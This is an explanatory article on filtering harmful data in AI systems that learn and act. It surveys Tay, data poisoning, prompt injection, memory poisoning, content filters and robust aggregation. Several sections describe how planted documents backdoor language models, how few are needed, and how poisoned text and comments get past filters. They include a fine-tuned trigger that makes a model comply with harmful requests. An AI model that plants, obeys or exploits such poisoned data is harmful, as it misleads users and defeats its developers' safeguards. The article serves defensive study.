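# Filtering harmful data in networked AI systems that learn and act

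## How harmful data reaches a system that learns and acts

A networked learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes with data it receives from many outside sources. Examples include a spam filter that retrains on users' reports and a language model that trains on web pages and keeps notes on its conversations. Harmful data is training data or input that makes such a system behave worse, whether somebody planted it on purpose or sent it in good faith. A filter here means any step that determines whether a piece of data may change or steer the system. Engineers have long worried about filtering outside data, and the worry grows as these systems start to pay invoices and edit software.

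The best-known early failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Microsoft built it to study casual conversation and made it talk like a 19-year-old American girl. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that the company had trained Tay's language on anonymized public data and that Tay would also record its chats to tailor its replies to each person. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter with more conversation. The company had some reason for confidence, since its earlier bot Xiaoice was already talking to 15 million people in China.

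Microsoft's research head, Peter Lee, wrote in the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that his team had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites company sources who said the filters covered vulgarity and the like. Still, within hours of the launch, Tay was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, according to Silicon UK.

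Exactly what went wrong is unclear, and Microsoft's explanations differ. In a statement that Fortune printed the next day, Microsoft blamed learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like a feature of the software. Lee's apology referred to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that Microsoft never described.

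BuzzFeed News claimed that Tay learned abuse from users and then produced it unprompted, but much of its evidence comes from a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay posted back whatever a user had typed. A program can do that without learning anything. In one exchange, Tay declined to make an anti-Semitic remark, then made one when the same user tried the game. The game doesn't explain every offensive post, since some came without the command. Even for those, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond doubted that "learning" was the right word. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot*, he argued that Tay recorded users' words, sliced them up and reassembled them.

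Tay is good evidence that strangers can make a public system behave badly within a day, despite filters its makers thought adequate, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside a model that learns from bad data. This limit matters because an ethical argument for built-in defences starts from this case.

### How examples change a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors on examples.

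Take a toy model with a single parameter, *w*, that predicts how long a delivery will take: minutes = *w* × kilometres. Suppose *w* is 2, so that the model predicts 20 minutes for a 10-kilometre trip. A record comes in of a 10-kilometre trip that took 25 minutes, which makes the error 5. A standard training rule then makes a small correction:

new *w* = old *w* + 0.001 × error × kilometres

Here *w* goes from 2 to 2.05, and the prediction for the trip rises to 20.5 minutes. Training repeats this step for every record in the data.

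If *w* starts again at 2 and the model receives a false record of 60 minutes for the same trip, the error is 40, *w* rises to 2.4 and the prediction rises to 24 minutes. The rule has no step for checking whether a record is true, so a true record of a van stuck in snow for 60 minutes would have moved *w* by the same amount. After twenty consecutive copies of the false record, the model predicts about 55 minutes, and a true record of 20 minutes is now far from the prediction. In practice, accurate records would keep pulling *w* back. If one record in twenty were false, this model's prediction would fluctuate around 22 minutes.

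A language model is a much larger formula, with billions of parameters, and its training examples are passages of text. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the model more likely to predict the word that comes next in each passage. The model doesn't store each fact it learns in a separate parameter, so a developer usually can't correct a fact by editing a single parameter.

Data can also affect a model's output without changing its parameters. When a user pastes an email into a chatbot, the email becomes part of the input, like "10 kilometres" above, and influences the answer. The next conversation starts from the same parameters.

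In 2016, the year of Tay, this was mostly a matter for researchers. Three years later, Microsoft (2019) treated it as a problem for its own security engineers in a February post announcing a research paper on securing machine learning. Microsoft wrote that models are "largely unable to discern between malicious input and benign anomalous data". Attackers don't need to break into a dataset if anyone can contribute to it. According to the post, malicious data in which the model initially has little confidence becomes trusted over time if there is enough of it and it stays in the right format.

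This is plausible because, in the toy model, the training rule treats the lie and the snowstorm identically, and twenty copies of the lie make it the norm. Still, the post calls these points "early findings" and gives no experiment or error rate for them, so they rest only on a large company's engineering experience. They also apply only to models without a separate filter, which may have information that the model lacks, such as who sent the record or what the weather was that day.

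The finding does rule out the easy fix of discarding everything unusual, because that would remove accurate reports of rare events, such as a snowstorm, along with false ones. Rejecting sound data, including rare but true observations, is a false rejection, and attackers can cause it deliberately. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its engineers, describes trolls who misuse certain words until an AI system bans those words. The system then locks out legitimate users whose names match a banned word.

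### Four entry points

Outside data can enter a system that learns and acts through its training data, the feedback its developer collects after release, the live input it reads while it works, and the memory it keeps between sessions. The same false statement has a different effect in each. As a hypothetical example, suppose the statement is that a supplier, Harlow Timber, has switched to a new bank account ending in 4471. The supplier has not switched accounts, and that account belongs to someone else.

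**Training data.** The statement is on web pages that a developer collects to train a model. Training nudges the model's parameters towards every sentence in the collection, including this one. One copy among billions of sentences will probably have no effect that a user could notice, but many copies may produce a model that answers "4471" when somebody asks. Deleting the web pages after training does not change the parameters, so the effect lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Until then, it can reach every user.

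Marshall and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website, intruders take over the site, and the model "has no notion that the data is tainted". Data poisoning means planting data so that a model trained on it behaves as the planter wants. They called it the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect it and developers relied on public datasets that nobody had vetted. For recovery, they recommend quarantining the bad data and retraining, or going back to an earlier version of the model. Both require provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Without that record, a team may know that its model is wrong about Harlow Timber but not know which sources to drop.

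**Feedback after release.** Developers also collect ratings, corrections and transcripts from users, and train on them. If users keep approving answers that contain the false number 4471, the model learns it at the next update. By then, the users who approved it may have stopped using the system. The model keeps the number until a later update reverses it. Some systems update continuously, so they learn from feedback without this delay. If the learning view of Tay is correct, Tay learned from its users in roughly this way.

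**Live input** is everything a model reads to handle the current request: the user's message, an attached invoice, a web page, a sensor reading. An email containing the false number can steer the model's answer to a question about Harlow Timber, but it has no other effect on the model, which does not retain the statement after the session ends. If the email also contains a command, and the system obeys it as though the user had given it, the attack is a prompt injection. The consequences can outlast the session, since ending it does not return money that has already left an account.

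**Stored memory.** Many systems now save notes and load them again later, so an input can affect a system long after it was read. After reading the email, the system might save the line "Harlow Timber: account ends in 4471". When a different employee asks it to prepare a payment three weeks later, the software puts that line into the model's input without the email it came from. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the effect lasts until someone deletes or overwrites the note, which takes seconds for a person who knows it exists. If an outsider plants such a note on purpose, the attack is called memory poisoning.

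Data can move from one entry point to another. An email becomes a note, the note shapes a conversation, and the transcript may end up in the next round of training. A developer who filters only the training set would then see the false account number in its own product's reply to a satisfied customer, where it looks more trustworthy than it did in the original email.

Harmful data could reach Microsoft's chatbot Tay in several of these ways. Microsoft had trained it on public text, it recorded its chats with each user, and its "repeat after me" game took live input directly from users. The public record doesn't show which of these produced which post. Each would have needed a different remedy, and for the game, Microsoft could have switched it off.

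### What authority adds

An employee in an accounts department asks a chatbot for Harlow Timber's bank details, and the chatbot gives the account ending in 4471. Even if the account is wrong, the answer has not yet caused any harm. The employee may remember a different number from last month or ring the supplier to check. The employee may also pay without checking, but a person has at least had the chance to stop the payment.

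If the company connects the same model, with the same false number, to its payment system and tells it to settle all invoices under £5,000, the model reads the invoice, looks up the account, sends the money and marks the bill as settled. The first sign of trouble is a reminder from Harlow Timber a month later.

The second system is an agent, a language model that takes actions with tools over several steps. It also has authority, which is the set of actions a system can take without a person approving each one. Tools alone don't give an agent authority. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine what it can do, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured it. An agent with a payment tool has no authority to pay if a person must approve each payment. But if that person approves forty payments an hour without reading them,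 the agent has most of that authority in practice.

With a chatbot, the reader is the last filter. When a system has the authority to act without a reader's review, earlier filters have to catch what the reader would have caught. Authority also makes false rejections more harmful. If Harlow Timber really had changed banks, an agent that rejected that information would have left a supplier unpaid, unless it had a sensible fallback for when it rejects an input it needs, such as asking a person.

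Nobody has directly counted how many agents have this sort of authority, but two studies from early 2026 give an idea. In one, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act on the outside world. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Over roughly the last year of that period, the number of servers (small programs that each offer a bundle of tools) able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578.

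The direction of these figures is hard to dispute, but they describe what developers install, which is quite different from what companies let agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 of his 19,388 servers to download data, and he warns that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The payment figure relies on a language model's classifications, which human checkers agreed with 83% of the time. Servers mainly for software and IT work made up 90% of server downloads, compared with 5% for business, finance and customer service. Among the medical tools, he found some that process images and none that authorise prescriptions, but he could not see private systems, which may go further.

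The other study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined 998,481 actions that the company's Claude models took through tools for outside customers. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half were software engineering.

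These findings are fairly reassuring but have some gaps. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated. Having a human "involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than having one approve each action. Even 0.8% of such a sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Humans were also involved less often in harder work, with some involvement in 67% of actions on complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

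People give an agent more authority as they get used to it. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they were still paying attention. But they were intervening after the agent had started to act, and an interruption cannot reverse a payment that has already gone through.

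## Filtering training data by its content

A developer's first chance to stop harmful data is before training, which is also when there is the most time to do it. A filter can work through training data for days, whereas a payment agent has to judge an invoice in seconds. The most common kind of filter is the content filter, which judges each document by its text alone, without considering who wrote it or whether other sources agree with it.

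### How a content filter works

The developer first has to define which data counts as harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a language model that lacked the biological knowledge most useful for making weapons. "Dangerous biology" is too vague to sort web pages by, so they took their definition from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on six topics close to bioweapons research. The questions are fairly harmless and serve as a proxy for knowledge that would be risky to publish in a test.

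The next step is to label samples. The team started with 24,453 papers close to the dangerous topics and 66,360 papers on general biology, all already collected for WMDP-Bio. A filter trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in a news story, so the team had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and a larger one label about 75,000 ordinary web pages.

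The team made two tools from these samples. One is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, and checking a page against it takes almost no computing. The other is a classifier, a small language model that reads a page and scores how likely it is to belong to the harmful class, from 0 to 1. Running the classifier on every page would take a lot of computing, so the team applied the blocklist first. About 92% of pages contained fewer than two listed terms and went straight into the training set, and only the rest needed the classifier. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model small enough for phones, whose training data was filtered with simpler rules, such as a list of unwanted websites. Those steps are also ordered to save computing, by discarding as much text as possible early on.

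The developer then sets a threshold, the score above which a page counts as harmful. In the final stage of training, a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2% of documents, and a threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5%. Deleting everything the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier, removed over 9%.

Finally, the developer has to decide what to do with the flagged pages. O'Brien and colleagues deleted them, and in some versions replaced them with biology pages that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on a normal amount of science. A developer can also edit the pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes redacting some content and removing sensitive personal details from the model's data. Flagged pages can also go to human reviewers, though this is impractical for web-sized datasets.

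### What filtering achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter, the blocklist alone, deleted about 35 million documents, or 8.42% of those in the main training stage.

In a version of the WMDP-Bio test that never shows the model the four possible answers side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered model scored 24%, about the same as guessing. When the answers were shown together, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered model scored 35%, which is better than guessing. The filtered model's average on four general tests was about half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered model's. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

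Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the topics that the filter had removed. This is probably because the later safeguards only suppress knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

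O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and a determined attacker could keep training for longer. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

However, the filter did not help when the dangerous information appeared in the model's input. The filtered models answered questions well when they were also given the abstract of a relevant paper. This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent with a search tool can look up a page that the filter removed from the training data. A second safeguard called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, made the models fail these questions. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it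 the abstract.

These are good results for a fairly narrow task. The models were small and had no training as chat assistants, and the tests were multiple-choice. The task also suits a content filter unusually well, because virology papers are full of words that rarely appear elsewhere, and the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in testing. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a filter can remove a topic, but it provides very little evidence that a filter can remove false statements. A false statement that Harlow Timber has changed its bank account uses the same words as a true one, so a blocklist can't separate them.

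### What AI companies have reported

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic to filter out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers on test documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written set of rules, did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines catching harmful text with sparing harmless text. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

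Chen and colleagues also tried using the large model as a second check on the small one, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on dangerous questions than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that their test documents caused this, since language models had written them and real web pages look different. If so, a filter's accuracy on artificial examples is a poor guide to its performance on the web.

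When only the small classifier filtered the training data, the trained model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure scores above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The experiment did not include fine-tuning attacks.

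Other companies have said less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weights model for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' public accounts of filtering and found that none of the developers explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the outcome.

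According to the 2026 Beam report, its developers removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data. They plan to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests they were still filtering by broad category.

### How few planted documents are enough

The dangerous biology papers in these experiments were publicly available on the web, and the developers knew what kind of text to look for. In data poisoning, an attacker chooses the text, and the developer may have no examples of it.

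Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their datasets had between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each dataset.

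The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though, at the standard ratio of data to parameters, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The planted backdoor made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Otherwise, the model behaved normally. Gibberish is a nuisance, but it is much easier to notice than an agent paying the wrong supplier. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

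Another of their experiments comes closer to real harm. They fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of clean and planted examples, and the planted ones trained it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But an attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data, and it is less clear how an outsider would get that. It is also still unknown whether 250 web pages could give an agent a harmful habit, and a more complicated behaviour may well need more pages.

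### Why rare documents are hard to filter

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them planted, and an excellent filter. The filter catches 99% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

- Planted documents caught: 250 × 0.99 = 247.5
- Planted documents missed: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5
- Sound documents removed: 99,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000

The filter leaves two or three planted documents in the data and throws out about a million sound ones. About one flagged document in 4,000 is planted. A person checking one a minute would need over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, so the developer would probably delete all the flagged documents unread.

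This trade may be acceptable. Two or three planted documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the *Deep Ignorance* models did fine without 8% of their data. The 99% accuracy is the weak point, because a classifier needs examples to reach that level and a poisoner doesn't have to provide any. Someone who knows about the filter can also plant 25,000 documents instead of 250, so that about 250 get through.

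Adding a second filter reduces false alarms if the developer deletes only the documents that both filters flag. If the second filter is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, the number of sound documents deleted falls to about 10,000, while about five planted ones remain. One person could review that many documents in a month. But two filters that both judge text by its content will probably make many of the same mistakes.

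In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a real filtering pipeline removes planted text. They simulated planted comments on web pages, without touching any live sites, and ran the pages through the public tools used to build the Dolma 3 dataset. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter.

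The filters rejected nearly 95% of pages with planted comments, but they also rejected 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. They were mostly rejecting pages for other reasons, such as being in the wrong language or having low-quality text. They also judge whole pages, so a planted comment can get through because the article above it is well written.

Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data, counting every stage and including the many pages without comments. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible. The estimate covers only one pipeline, and the 0.13% figure may be too high if websites block many of the comments.

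Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed strange strings, like those used to make a model write gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A good rewrite preserves what a page says, so the false account number for Harlow Timber would have a fair chance of surviving.

Planted text that gets into the training data does not always have a lasting effect. In a separate experiment, the team trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% with clean data. After ordinary training as an assistant, the figure was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The later training removed most of the effect,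 and removed more of it in larger models. This may not hold for other kinds of planted text, since the experiment tested only mild preferences between brands.

A filter's mistakes may harm people other than the developer who chose it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that medical researchers often reuse shared models that others trained on biomedical articles or patient records. A hospital that adopts one of these models also inherits the effects of any poisoned data the original filter missed. Some poisoned text looks entirely harmless, so a filter that judges content alone cannot catch it.

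### The case against heavy filtering

A filter's mistakes are concentrated in text that resembles its target, so they can do more damage than losing the same number of pages at random. Losing a random million pages out of 100 million would hardly matter. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary medical writing. Judging by the shares each version removed, the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 would have kept about eight in nine of the pages the blocklist deleted from the main training data. Chen and colleagues similarly found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

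Filtering out virology text makes a model less useful to a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", since a developer who wants one model with advanced virology and one without it has to train two models. Anthropic and the research firm AE Studio developed an alternative in which only a separate module of the model learns from virology text during training, and the developer can delete that module afterwards. This worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used it in any of its Claude products, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate.

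Removing smaller pieces of text can also limit the damage. Most filters discard whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. It also suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by teaching the removed material to the filtered one, which takes fairly little compute, instead of training it from scratch.

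Filters can also remove some people's writing more than others'. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four common filters for training data, including a list of slurs and a list of sexual terms. If a racist post and a page by people discussing the abuse they receive both contain a listed word, a word list treats them the same way. It may also delete sexual health advice. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested drops any page that a program rates as less than 65% likely to be English, which could exclude text in a strong dialect. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering, and cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu and colleagues, 2021).

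Some removals may be deliberate. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques could serve censors, argues that the same filters allow "targeted suppression of information". A developer could remove a particular historical event with just a keyword list, or a viewpoint with a classifier. If the filtered dataset is public, other developers may train on it without knowing that anything is missing. The objection applies to any filter whose definition of harm is secret, and most companies keep their definitions secret.

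There is also some evidence that removing bad text can backfire. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models generally became more toxic but also easier to correct.

Li and colleagues mainly tried to correct the models by steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes to push it away from toxic language. On a scale from 0 to 100, weak steering lowered toxicity to 36 in the model trained on clean text and to 16 in the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%. Li and colleagues think a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to form a distinct internal representation of toxicity. Without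 one, steering is less precise and interferes with other things.

The benefit depended on the method of correction. With ordinary fine-tuning it was tiny, a toxicity score of 38 compared with 39. Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic, at 50 compared with 41, so anyone who removed the correction would be left with the more toxic model. The models were very small by current standards. The study is a good reason to test a toxicity filter before relying on it, but it doesn't justify adding abusive text to a training set.

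This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where removing bad text worked well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against technical knowledge than against tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model can pick up a tendency from all sorts of text because it doesn't depend on precise facts. This explanation is still speculative, though it fits both sets of results. A supplier's account number is also a precise fact from a small number of documents, so deleting the documents that give a false number should work, but a filter would need information besides the text to identify them.

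## Filtering data by comparison with other sources

A filter can also judge a contribution only by whether it fits the others. Suppose ten sites along a river each report how far the water rose overnight. Nine report 1 centimetre and one reports 50. The mean is 5.9 centimetres, which is wrong for every site. The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, is 1. If the tenth site had reported 5,000, the mean would have been 500.9 and the median would still have been 1.

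The median works as long as fewer than half of the sites are wrong, but it doesn't show why the tenth site differs. Its sensor may have broken, somebody may have tampered with it, or the river may really be flooding there.

### Combining updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends out the current model. Each participant trains it on its own records and sends back an update, a list of the changes those records would make to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts another round. The delivery-time model has a single parameter, *w*, so an update would be one number, such as +0.05.

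Hospitals are interested in this method because privacy rules often stop them from pooling patient records. But the server never receives the records, so it can't filter them and can only compare the updates with each other.

Averaging participants' contributions is risky. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single bad participant can make the average any value it chooses, and that weighting the participants differently doesn't help. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything, through a fault or through malice.

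One alternative is the trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server sorts the proposed changes, drops the *f* largest and the *f* smallest, and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of bad participants the server is prepared for. In the river example with *f* = 1, the server drops the 50 and one of the 1s, and the remaining eight reports average 1.

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. With *n* participants, it takes each update, finds the *n* − *f* − 2 others closest to it, and adds up the squared distances to them. The server then keeps the update with the lowest score. Suppose five participants send one-number updates and the server prepares for one bad participant, so that each update has two neighbours:

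| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 2,371.69 + 2,391.21 | 4,762.90 |

Krum keeps 1.0 and discards the other four, including three that were probably fine. Multi-Krum, a variant, discards fewer updates by averaging several low-scoring ones. Both methods compare each update only with its nearest neighbours. Otherwise, distant updates would affect which one looks central, and two bad participants working together could exploit that.

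Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 to be less than *n*, where *f* is the number of bad participants and *n* is the total. Krum can therefore tolerate three bad participants out of ten or one out of five, but none out of four. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a modified version that tolerates any number below half, which is the best possible.

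The original guarantee also assumes that all honest participants draw their records from the same pool, so their updates differ only by chance. This assumption is reasonable for a company that splits one dataset across its own machines, but it fits hospitals poorly because they treat different patients.

### Why outliers are hard to spot in many dimensions

A real update contains thousands or billions of numbers, and methods that work for one number can fail badly for that many. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that taking the median of each number separately leaves a small error in each, and these errors add up. The total error can grow with the square root of how many numbers the update contains, so it can be a thousand times larger for a million numbers than for one.

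Removing the records furthest from the centre doesn't reliably protect the average from bad data. Suppose each record contains 10,000 measurements, and in honest records each measurement varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. By Pythagoras, a typical honest record is √10,000 = 100 units from the centre. If a tenth of the records are bad, each off by 10 units in the same direction, their typical distance is √(10,000 + 100), or about 100.5. Honest distances already vary by about 0.7 either way, so a distance check would miss most of the bad records, even though together they move the average by 1 unit.

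The bad records are much easier to find as a group. In most directions the variance of the data is 1, but in the direction of the bad records it is about 10. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, built a filter on this idea, known as a spectral filter:

1. Find the direction in which the records vary most.
2. If the variance there is no higher than honest data should have, stop and average the records that remain.
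3. Otherwise, remove the records that lie furthest out in that direction and go back to step 1.

In the example, nearly all honest records lie within 4 units of zero in the suspicious direction and the bad ones lie near 10, so a single pass would remove almost all the bad ones. The proof shows that each pass brings the set closer to the original honest data. The final error depends on the share of bad records but not on the number of dimensions, which no earlier method had achieved in a practical amount of computing time.

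The error never reaches zero, however much data there is. The filter also requires a rough estimate of how much honest data should vary. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) relaxed the assumptions and ran the method in hundreds of dimensions, which is useful for biological datasets but far fewer than a language model has. An honest group can also create extra variance. If a tenth of the records came from a children's hospital, step 3 might remove those records.

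### Planted data that looks normal

Data sanitization is a common, simpler kind of filter, in which a developer removes the training records that look most anomalous and trains on the rest. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five versions. Some measure how far a record lies from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours. Another discards records that fit badly with a model trained on all the data.

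All five defences stopped the existing attacks that the team tried, but the team then designed attacks that evaded them. Planted records equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

Each planted record could look normal because of the others. A record far from all the honest data doesn't look isolated if a few similar ones are beside it. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit independent errors, such as sensor noise, and that testing defences only on basic attacks can give false confidence.

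The attacker in this experiment knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the models were simple linear classifiers, so a real outsider would probably do worse. The experiment still shows that a planted record doesn't have to look unusual.

In federated learning, harmful updates can also pass a filter that compares them with other updates. *Fairis* (2026) discusses attacks that make a model treat groups of people unfairly while barely changing its overall accuracy. Krum and the trimmed mean measure distance between updates, and the updates from these attacks are a normal distance from the rest.

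### How much bad data any learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, also proved a limit that applies to every filter of this kind. For a learner to reach an error rate of *e*, the malicious share of its data must be below *e*/(1 + *e*), which is about 9.1% for a 10% error rate and 0.99% for a 1% error rate.

A simplified version of the proof uses a medical example. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare gene, and a drug is safe for them. A model learns from 10,000 patient records, of which 9,901 are honest and 99 are malicious. About 99 of the honest records describe patients with the gene and show that the drug is safe. The 99 malicious records also describe patients with the gene but falsely show that the drug is harmful.

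The model now has 99 records on each side. It would have the same data if the drug were harmful and the other 99 records were the malicious ones, so no algorithm can do better than guess. If the guess is wrong, the model is wrong about every patient with the gene, which is 1% of patients. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does more data with the same share of malicious records.

The model can reduce the expected damage by tossing a coin for each patient, since it will then be wrong about only half of them. Blanc (2026) showed in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that such randomness can halve the best achievable error in general. A 1% error target would then allow a malicious share of nearly 2%, but few doctors would want a system that chooses prescriptions at random.

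The limit applies to the worst case. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that when errors are random, such as a clerk's occasional labeling mistakes, many algorithms can reach any accuracy as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Harmful data sent in good faith is often closer to this case. The limit also assumes that the learner has only the records. If provenance showed that all 99 records of harm came from one account opened last week, the learner could easily break the tie.

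A backdoor can succeed with far less bad data. The 250 documents that worked on Souly and colleagues' largest model made up a share of its training data about 6,000 times smaller than 0.99%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about average error on ordinary cases. Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can still have a very low average error. Kearns and Li note that a learner can ignore extremely rare examples because they add so little to the error.

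When the trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses, the attacker also has no honest documents about it to match. In the medical example, by contrast, it took 99 malicious records to match 99 honest ones.

Average error is a poor target for an agent with authority to act. An agent that pays 9,999 of 10,000 invoices correctly has an error rate of 0.01%, even if the other invoice was the largest of the year and the money went to a thief.

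### Limiting the damage by voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, without trying to find the bad data. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part using only the item itself, so adding one item never moves another to a different part. All the models vote on how to classify a new input.

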